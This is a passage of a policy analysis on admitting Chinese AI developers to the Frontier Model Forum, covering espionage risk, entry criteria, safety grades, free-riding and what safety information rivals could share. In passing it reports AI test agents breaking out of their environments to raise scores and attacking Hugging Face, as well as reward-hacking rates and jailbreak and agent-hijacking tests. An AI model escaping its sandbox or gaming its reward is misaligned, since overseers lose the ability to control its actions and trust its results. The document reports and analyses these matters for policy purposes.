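Even a Chinese member that kept its promises might have to hand over what it had learned if the state demanded it. The most detailed account of this risk is Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions and does not discuss membership of the Forum. It cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts, which found that Chinese policy creates regular routes from commercial laboratories into military use. American officials go further and say that DeepSeek has willingly supported military and intelligence operations.

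The contracts prove less than the officials claim. They show that the Chinese army uses DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek's staff report to the army. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor can build a military system on them without the company's help or permission.

Still, the Forum's subject matter makes even a modest risk serious. Suppose a member reports that its newest model can plan an attack on a power grid, and describes the test that revealed this. A developer would read the report as a warning, but an intelligence service could use it to learn what models can now do and how to get a model to do it. An unfixed jailbreak is just as useful to both.

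Many American members have voluntary channels to Washington, including to CAISI, as Meserole told Congress, so a Chinese company that reported its own weaknesses to the Forum would likewise worry that Washington might learn of them. That does not reduce the risk for the American members, but it suggests that both sides would want the same limits on what they disclose. The objection is strongest against sharing unfixed flaws and tests of dangerous abilities. It has little force against sharing a warning that agents in training tend to break out of their test environments, which would do good even if it reached a ministry. Just Security recommends that the Commerce Department add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled items and technology only under licence. But it also recommends a narrow exception for dialogues on AI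 safety, so that the penalties do not accidentally cut off legitimate collaboration.

### Less candour in the room

Even a Chinese member that passed nothing on could weaken the Forum, because the other members might stop sharing information. The Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary, and members already hold back. According to the Bloomberg report, doubts about what competition law permits have limited even the exchange on distillation, and Meserole asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on both competition and export control law.

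If Anthropic found a jailbreak that also worked on its competitors' models, it could now tell the five other members immediately, and each could start on a fix. If Moonshot were also a member, Anthropic's lawyers would probably advise it to wait until its own fix was ready, or its engineers would call two or three people they trusted at other companies. Members would then share little through the formal channel. Moonshot would gain almost nothing, and existing members who weren't called would lose warnings they now receive.

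The present members' cooperation despite their rivalries is a poor precedent for admitting Chinese developers, because Chinese competition brought them together. Supporters can cite a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which notes that well-known tensions between the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop the two companies from cooperating on distillation. But FDD wrote in April that China's effort to steal American AI had "begun to turn foes into friends".

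If members share little with each other beyond what they publish, though, admitting a Chinese developer could not make them much less candid. But the developer would also learn little, which would remove much of the argument for admitting it.

### The lead as a safety margin

Chinese laboratories trail American ones by six or seven months. Opponents of admission see this gap as a protection that sharing information would erode, while supporters see it as time to warn the Chinese developers.

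Opponents of admission argue that dangerous abilities should appear first at companies that test for them and keep control of the model, so that those companies can give defenders a head start. Meserole told Congress that one of the best answers to AI-enabled attacks is to let defenders use advanced abilities first. He cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which offer strong models to people who find and repair security flaws. A seven-month lead gives a hospital or water company that long to make repairs before an open-weight model of equal ability is available to everyone. If a Chinese member learned something in the Forum that saved it two months of work, that time would shrink to five months.

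American companies and officials often defend America's lead in AI on broader grounds. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House science office that the government's AI plan could ensure that American-led AI "built on democratic principles" prevailed over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic says it supports export controls on chips to help keep America's lead, and that distillation undermines those controls. Amodei's plea against chip sales to China is also a view on trade and does not settle who should belong to the Forum. Bessent has said China can never get ahead of the United States, according to The Next Web. In July he wrote that when Chinese companies' distillation crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

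The safety argument against admission depends on American developers being safer than Chinese ones. They are probably better at preventing misuse, judging by the wide gap in CAISI's jailbreak tests. Their record on controlling their own agents is worse, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI.

A lead protects the public if the companies in front use the time to test, help defenders or slow down. Amodei wants to use it that way. Bessent, who rejects a pause, mainly wants to keep the lead. If those companies use every month gained to build the next model sooner, the hospital gets its head start on one model and then faces the same problem with another.

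Critics of the argument can also doubt that the Forum much affects the size of the lead. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models while every Chinese developer was outside the Forum. Computing power probably matters far more. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI and China 14%. Distillation matters too, though Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against it mainly affect the later training that improves an existing model, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind a new flagship. A seat at safety workshops matters little compared with either, unless the members discuss how they developed a dangerous ability as well as how they contained it.

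Using a safety body to guard the lead would also do diplomatic harm. China's Commerce Ministry already says that Washington uses distillation as a pretext to preserve an American monopoly. If the Forum's members refused a qualified Chinese applicant to stay ahead, they would give the ministry an example to cite.

### A good name on credit

The last objection is that membership of the Forum would help the accused laboratories present themselves as purely commercial. Just Security recommends several penalties, including formally designating them as Chinese military companies or as part of the defence sector. One attraction of designation is that it would make this image harder to maintain, which might affect their investors, academic partners and customers in other countries.

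European companies and public bodies already use DeepSeek's models, which are cheap. If a purchasing officer at a public body is considering them and sees DeepSeek listed beside Google and Anthropic as a member of the Forum, an AI safety organisation, he may well take the listing as an assurance of safety, although the Forum does not certify models. DeepSeek would benefit immediately, whether or not it later gave anything in return.

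American members did not earn their good reputations through inspection either, and American laboratories face lawsuits over training models on other people's work without permission. Elon Musk answered Anthropic's accusations in February by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns deliberately evaded access controls through fraudulent accounts, and that American courts can hold American companies liable for copyright infringement. The distinction is fair, but it concerns how the companies obtained data and has little bearing on the safety of their models, which the purchasing officer wants to know about.

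The reputation a company gains from membership can also give the other members leverage over it. If DeepSeek's sales in Europe came to depend partly on its standing in the Forum, the other members could threaten to expel it for releasing a dangerous model. But the threat would work only if they were willing to expel a Chinese company publicly during a trade dispute between the US and Chinese governments.

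## Would Chinese developers meet the entry criteria and keep their promises?

If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek applied to the Frontier Model Forum in December 2026, all three could probably prove that they build frontier models. Z.ai and DeepSeek would fail the requirement for published safety guidelines, and Moonshot very likely would too. A company can write guidelines in a few weeks, but it is harder to predict whether it would follow them. The best evidence is how Chinese developers have acted on their existing promises.

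### Models that clear the bar

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers one way to apply the Forum's 12-month test, because it combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, published a table of scores in May 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had the highest score (147.27) of the models in the table that had been available for at least a year at the end of that month.

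| Model | Released | ECI score | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.60 | 4.33 higher |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.94 | 2.67 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.46 | 0.81 lower |

Moonshot and Z.ai pass. DeepSeek narrowly misses with V3.2, but by then it had released a stronger model, V4-Pro. The margins are small. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for K2.6 (148.44 to 159.28) and o3 (144.19 to 154.26) overlap, so the index alone cannot prove that K2.6 is better.

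The bar also rises as stronger models reach a year since their release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45 in the same table, had been out for a year by early December 2026. K2.6 would then no longer qualify Moonshot, and the company would have to rely on the newer Kimi K3. A model that matches the best one from four months earlier stays above the bar for eight months after its release, and a model that is seven months behind stays above it for five. Moonshot released K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April and K3 in July, so it replaces its models fast enough to stay above the bar.

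The applicants' chances therefore depend on how far behind they are, and estimates vary. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025, when Epoch last measured the gap. American companies publish some open-weight models too, so this is not quite the gap between China and the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the two countries and puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind.

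The Forum also accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities as proof, and two government institutes have made some. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the Chinese models have been catching up on cyber tasks. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities.

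In a broader evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testing office CAISI found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private so that no developer could train on it.

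That result fits a wider suspicion that public tests overstate the abilities of open models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, which still passes. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an October finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Doubling that would give 12 to 14 months, which fails. The newsletter Interconnects argues that neither Epoch nor CAISI gives a complete picture, because both run models in a simple standard set-up without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

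Still, AISI and CAISI relied partly on their own tests and found lags of four to seven months. A board rejecting Moonshot or Z.ai on capability would have to ignore both findings. DeepSeek has a smaller margin, but V4-Pro should also have met the capability requirement when it came out.

### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

The applications would fail on the requirement to publish guidelines. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, states that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one.

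For Z.ai this is also a broken promise, since it signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024 as Zhipu. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess risks and when they would decline to release a model. They also promised to define which severe risks they consider intolerable and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the hosts expected to see the results before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the summit, and found no framework from Z.ai.

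MiniMax and 01.AI, an open-source model developer founded by the investor Kai-fu Lee, signed only in February 2025, days before the summit. The Index covers neither company, and neither appears to have published a framework. The failure is not limited to Chinese companies. Mistral, a French developer, also signed the Seoul Commitments, and the Index recommends that it publish a full framework, as it does for the three Chinese companies.

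DeepSeek was one of the 17 companies that signed China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The commitments carry some official weight, since a think tank under China's industry ministry announced them. They cover testing for severe threats, openness about what models can do and how they fail, and internal structures for security. They go further than the Seoul text on data security and include a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But Singer points out that the Chinese text, unlike the Seoul text, does not centre on red lines and what a company does when a model crosses one. He suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to encourage the industry.

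DeepSeek could therefore keep every promise it made in December 2024 and still not have a document that satisfies the Forum. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has kept those promises, because nobody seems to have published an account of what the 17 companies did afterwards, and the text set no thresholds that an outsider could check. The commitments therefore can't be cited as a record of either broken promises or good conduct.

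### Reviews that could stop a launch

The Forum also wants evidence that an applicant reviews its models and that the review can delay or suspend a release. DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and develops internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. None of this shows that anyone at either company can delay or suspend a release.

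In China, the power to hold back a model may lie with the state. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, reported in November that Beijing had sent officials from its internet regulator and planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Reuters had reported in July that regulators were considering restrictions on overseas access to such models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If Beijing held a model back, the public would get the protection the Forum's criterion is meant to secure, but the developer would not have shown any judgement of its own.

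Open weights partly help an applicant meet the requirement to support outside evaluation. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission, which no outsider can do with Claude or GPT. But AISI announced that it would test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights, too late for the results to affect the decision to publish them.

CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyberattack ability, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's own tests of the model gave mixed results, though better than those for the DeepSeek models a year earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests even after a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that required it to build working exploits with no malicious purpose stated. It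 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models.

Z.ai should have no trouble meeting the remaining requirement, to take part and contribute funding for at least three years. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value by July 2026 at $65 billion.

### Grades and counts

The Future of Life Institute's Index is the broadest attempt to grade Chinese and Western developers on one scale. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six fields. Seven outside experts, one of them from Renmin University in Beijing, graded the evidence on each company against fixed standards rather than against the other companies. Each company's score is the average of their grades, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

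| Company | In the Forum | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | yes | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | yes, as Google | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | yes | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | no | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | no | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
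| DeepSeek | no | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | no | F | 0.33 | F | F |

All four Forum members in the Index rank above everyone else. But Z.ai's score is closer to Meta's than Meta's is to Anthropic's, and both Z.ai and Alibaba score above the American company xAI. If Meta is good enough for the Forum, the overall grades give no obvious reason to turn Z.ai away. The last two columns give a better reason, because they cover what the Forum asks about, and Meta is well ahead of Z.ai in both.

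The grades measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The Institute relied mainly on public information, which it concedes makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Z.ai and the four Forum members answered the Institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The Index also gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to sign that and still run good tests. To limit bias, the Institute gave its experts a description of Chinese regulation, but they concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings came largely from that regulation rather than the companies' own efforts.

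The grades don't show progress either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. By the following July, Z.ai's overall grade had fallen from D to D-, and the new edition described its deference to government guidance on existential risk as "complete passivity". DeepSeek fell from D to F, and OpenAI from C+ to C.

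A count that the American research firm SemiAnalysis published in October 2026 makes the Chinese record look much worse. The firm searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), and only nine (about 1%) had a result at or before launch, as The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports.

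The counting rules explain part of this. The researchers accepted only a measured result or a substantive finding about a named model, on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general assurance that the company had tested the model did not count. According to Arab48, they also did not extend a flagship's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that published a safety report on its largest model and released seven smaller sizes without one would score one out of eight. The list also included 116 research models, which few people would expect to come with a safety report. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, since they name and divide their releases differently, and stressed that it had measured what outsiders can verify.

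The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis's report gave no comparable figures for American developers, which have published safety reports for some of their major launches. The 3.6% figure therefore cannot show that Chinese developers disclose less. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful because the number of small variants does not affect it. The Forum's information-sharing agreement covers almost the same three subjects, so a Chinese applicant would have little published work to show in the fields where members most want information from one another.

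### A member that takes more than it gives

A company with so little to show might join mainly to listen. *Free-riding* means benefiting from others' disclosures or restraint without reciprocating. Comparing what the newcomer takes with what it gives is misleading, though people who worry about free-riding tend to do it.

In an example with invented numbers, the Forum has six members, and each sends the others 10 warnings a year. Each warning is worth 1 point to every member that receives it. A Chinese developer joins, sends 2 warnings a year and receives 60. Each old member gains 2 points a year from the newcomer's warnings, but it also reveals its own 10 warnings to one more competitor. If it loses 0.1 points per warning by doing so, it is 1 point better off overall. If it loses 0.2 points per warning it breaks even, and if it loses 0.3 it is 1 point worse off.

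The old members come out ahead as long as

*g × v > n × h*

where *g* is the number of warnings the newcomer sends, *v* is what each is worth to an old member, *n* is the number of warnings each old member sends, and *h* is the harm from letting the newcomer read one. The newcomer takes 30 times as many warnings as it gives, but that ratio does not appear in the condition. A stingy member is tolerable if its presence does little harm.

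How few warnings the newcomer sends matters less than whether the old members grow cautious and whether the newcomer acts on the warnings it receives. If each old member sends 9 warnings instead of 10, each loses 5 points, one for every other old member. The newcomer's 2 warnings don't make up for that loss, and each old member ends up 3.9 points worse off than before. But if the newcomer sends nothing and uses the 60 warnings to repair its own models, each repair might spare every old member 0.05 points of harm, for instance from attacks on its customers. Each old member would then gain 3 points and lose 1, ending up 2 points better off.

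Nobody outside the Forum knows the real values. The thin public record suggests that a Chinese developer would send few warnings, though a company that publishes little might still talk to its peers in confidence. It matters more whether the developer would act on the warnings it received, which is also unknown, and its own test results would help outsiders judge that. Z.ai reported no safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, which is a bad sign mainly because that evidence is missing, and less because it shows an unwillingness to share.

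### Cheating on a delay

Free-riding on restraint is different because the harm it does depends on timing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the members of a stricter body agree to wait three months before releasing any model that can break into a certain kind of network, so that defenders can make repairs. If a Chinese member six months behind ignores the rule and releases its model as soon as it reaches that ability, the defenders will already have had six months. If it were only two months behind, its cheating would cut their time from three months to two. Cheating shortens the defenders' time only when the agreed delay is longer than the cheater's lag, which on current estimates means a delay of more than four to seven months.

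Also, nobody can recall published weights, even after a delayed release. An open-weight developer could wait the full three months and still leave the public in more danger than a closed developer that released its model early. For a Chinese member, the promise that matters would be not to publish certain weights at all, but most of the leading Chinese developers have built their reputations on publishing weights.

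That choice may come soon. In June Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and could write working attacks for them, and Anthropic restricted access to it. Chinese models were still some way behind Mythos in the summer. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in CAISI's assessment and an early version of Mythos scored 57.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

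Weaker models can already do damage. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai's decision about a much stronger model would be better evidence of its restraint than any commitment it signs. If it published the weights of a Mythos-level model without first showing what the model could do, the case for trusting it with a seat would be very weak.

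### The members' own record

Supporters of admission can fairly reply that the present members do not keep their promises either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. The Index also finds that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. Both companies might struggle to meet a strict reading of the Forum's criterion on safety reviews.

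Members' models do not always behave better than Chinese ones. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from its new Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs the same tests on models from different countries. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, as were open-weight models from the American company Nvidia. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in 62.8% of cases and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Open-weight models were also generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and Nvidia's was the most vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text it was processing.

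The reply is more convincing about restraint than about disclosure. The Institute could report that Anthropic had retreated from its pledge because Anthropic had published both the old version and the new one. Z.ai has no framework, so nobody could detect a similar retreat. Critics can hold a company to a promise it has published, even if the company later weakens it. That is a good reason for the Forum to insist on published guidelines from Chinese applicants, even though its own members have loosened theirs.

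Western companies also set conditions to protect themselves against free-riding. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said that they could support a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None has promised to stop first. A Chinese developer could make the same offer, which would give about as much assurance as the Western ones until someone could verify it.

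Among the American companies, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access, and OpenAI has since announced that it allows at least some form of this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. The Forum's criteria, as of June 2025, did not require such access. If the members gave evaluators this access and then asked Moonshot or Z.ai to do the same, they would no longer have to guess whether a new member acted on their warnings.

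## What safety information would pass, and who would gain?

Even a Chinese member that acted on every warning could also use the information in other ways. Much safety knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that it can be used to protect or to harm. If Anthropic tells Moonshot about a way round Claude's safeguards, Moonshot can look for the same weakness in its own Kimi models, but anyone who gets hold of the message can try the method on Claude. Some findings also help a developer build a better model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model safer and improve its performance.

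A test result alone is also useful to a competitor. If OpenAI reported that an unreleased model could break into a well-defended network, Z.ai would learn roughly how far ahead OpenAI was. It would also learn that present methods can produce such a model, which would help it decide how to use its computing power.

### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues, who include Singer and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked which kinds of technical safety research geopolitical rivals could pursue together at an acceptable risk. They start from four dangers:

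- The work could advance what AI can do everywhere, including its harmful abilities.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets from other fields. Two countries that studied how AI might attack critical computer systems might each have to describe their own.
- It could give a partner an opening to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

They then examine four areas of research for these dangers.

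| Area | Example | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | checking how much computing power a training run used | it confirms claims about a model without improving the model | inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself |
| Protocols | safety frameworks, a common definition of an incident | it writes down what all sides already know | states and companies could bend a standard to their own advantage |
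| Infrastructure | shared computers, software for running tests | general testing software gives away little | the same tools and computers can help to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | tests of what a model can do | tests for false or biased content involve few secrets | the tricks that draw out a model's best performance also work outside the test |

The paper rates verification and protocols as easier areas for cooperation than the other two, though it doesn't advise against cooperating on those. It relies on examples, does not measure any of the dangers, and leaves the benefits to later work.

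One of its historical examples resembles the question of admission. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Although it was ahead, the United States shared the designs because an accidental explosion would have endangered both countries. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safeguards are often harder to explain without revealing sensitive information. A detailed account of how a filter recognises dangerous questions about biology may also show which questions it misses.

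*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting of scientists, is more optimistic about cooperation on evaluations. It lists certain risk evaluations, along with verification mechanisms and risk-management standards, among the areas where competing companies and countries would all gain from working together, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The two texts are compatible if "certain" excludes tests for weapons. The aircraft comparison fits reports of AI accidents, such as agents escaping during a test, better than reports of jailbreaks. Boeing's report of a cracked part helps Airbus inspect its own aircraft and is of little use to a saboteur, whereas a report of a jailbreak gives an attacker a method to use.

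The Forum's published best practices are the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can write together. Its confidential exchange covers weaknesses, attackers and dangerous abilities, which are much closer to the more sensitive evaluations they discuss. Their reasoning therefore supports letting Chinese developers help draft common practices more than it supports giving them access to the exchange.

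### What the members exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged information in all three categories of their agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members have also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should handle dual-use questions about cybersecurity and biology, and to build datasets for testing this. The Forum wants to pass on some tools and resources that it considers too hazardous to publish. Members therefore hold material that outsiders cannot read, but the Forum gives no figures or examples that would show how useful it is.

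In May the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) set out nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety or security. A member that receives a jailbreak may, for example, strengthen its own safeguards against it, look for the same flaw in its own systems, or generate training data to close a known safety gap. Recipients are in effect promising to follow these limits internally. Other members can't easily check whether Meta does, and checking Moonshot would be no easier.

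According to both documents, the Forum intends to bring other frontier AI companies into the exchange, and the February update mentions a trial with non-members. A Chinese developer might therefore receive some warnings without joining the Forum. Neither document names candidates or excludes anyone by nationality, but the May brief describes the six members as "the organizations at the frontier of AI development", which leaves out xAI as well as every Chinese company.

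### Putting four warnings to the test

A piece of safety information is a reason to admit a Chinese developer only if it would be useful to the developer, is too dangerous to publish, and is still safe enough to share with a company that may have to give it to its government. Information that can be published doesn't support admission, because Moonshot's engineers can read a public report as easily as Google's can. Little information meets all three conditions, and most of what does is knowledge that criminals or amateurs could misuse but that would add little to what a large state can already do.

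Members might also warn one another about a safeguard weakness that several companies' models share. Each affected developer, including Moonshot, could repair the models it runs on its own servers. Moonshot could not repair weights that people have already downloaded, so for those the warning would only help with the next release. Until the repairs are done, anyone with a working bypass can get whatever dangerous help the strongest affected model can give. Criminals would gain more from a leak than a state would, because an intelligence service can pay people to look for bypasses full-time. The companies can publish the weakness once they have repaired their models, so membership would give Moonshot the warning perhaps a few weeks early. A general description, without the inputs that exploit the weakness, would give Moonshot much of the same benefit at less risk.

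Information about state-linked hacking campaigns is much less suitable for sharing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. To find the same attackers on its own service, another developer would need *indicators*, technical traces such as network addresses, account details and patterns of activity. These are useful only while the attackers don't know that anyone is looking for these traces. If Anthropic's attribution was right, giving current indicators to a company in Beijing would risk passing them to the Chinese state. The company would also have little use for them, because hackers who prefer an open-weight Chinese model can run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor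 them.

Anthropic published an account of the campaign without listing indicators, which drew complaints from some security researchers. Chinese developers could read the account like everyone else. The problem would also arise in the other direction, since Z.ai would be very unlikely to tell six American competitors that it had caught an American intelligence agency misusing its service. Criminal gangs are a better subject for an exchange because neither government openly protects them. Bucknall and colleagues cite US-China agreements to combat cryptocurrency money laundering as a recent case of rivals cooperating against such groups.

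Every developer of agents wants to hear about accidents like the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. The general lesson, that agents may break out of a test environment to raise their score, is of almost no use to an attacker. The details are more sensitive if they include unrepaired flaws in software that other companies also use, and they may show competitors how OpenAI trains its agents. But OpenAI and METR both published accounts of the incident, so Chinese developers got most of the lesson without belonging to any safety body.

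Most of members' smaller accidents, by contrast, never become public. If an agent finds a gap in its test environment and an engineer closes it the same afternoon, nobody has a duty to announce it. The Forum argues in its May brief that voluntary exchange suits such near misses better than formal incident reports. Reports of the lesser incidents that Amodei mentions in his essay would help a Chinese developer prevent the same accidents, and the developer can't get them any other way. They would also do little harm in the hands of its government. Of the kinds of information considered here, these reports are the strongest reason for admission. The companies might still refuse to share them, because a competitor's sales staff or Chinese state media could use them to embarrass the companies.

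The parts of a biological misuse test result carry different risks. The main finding, for instance that a model gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous procedure, is a useful warning to developers whose models will soon be as capable. American companies already publish such findings in the safety reports on some of their major models. The questions, the model's answers and the methods for drawing out its best performance are far more dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such methods can directly improve a rival's model, and that a precise score gives someone who wants a dangerous model a target. The worst outcome would be a leak from the newly admitted developer to people with no laboratory of their own, since a state already has biologists.

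Chinese developers publish so little testing in this field that they would probably gain more from having their own models tested than from seeing another company's results. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that a secure environment can run an evaluation while keeping the test data private, so the developers would not need to see the questions. For an open-weight model, a Forum member could run the tests itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and send the developer its score. Neither method requires the developer to join the Forum.

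### What spies can get already

Some opponents of admission think a seat in the Forum would help China spy on AI companies. How much this matters depends on what spies can already reach. The best documented theft of AI secrets for use in China involved an employee with ordinary access to his company's network. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that he copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year, starting in 2022. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models. A Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. In one document, the company promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

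In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the seven theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He then sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

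The judge's finding covered only what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until later in 2023. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the outcome as proof of theft but not of state involvement. People should therefore be careful about citing the case as evidence that China's government collects whatever Chinese companies learn. It does show that valuable knowledge can leave an American laboratory for China even when no Chinese company belongs to an American industry body.

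The Forum's agreement also wouldn't have covered Ding's files. It doesn't include chip designs or training software, so a Chinese member could not obtain them by asking. Ordinary business has sometimes given much wider access than the Forum offers. Until 2025, Microsoft used engineers based in China to support the US Defense Department's cloud systems, and it stopped after ProPublica reported on the practice.

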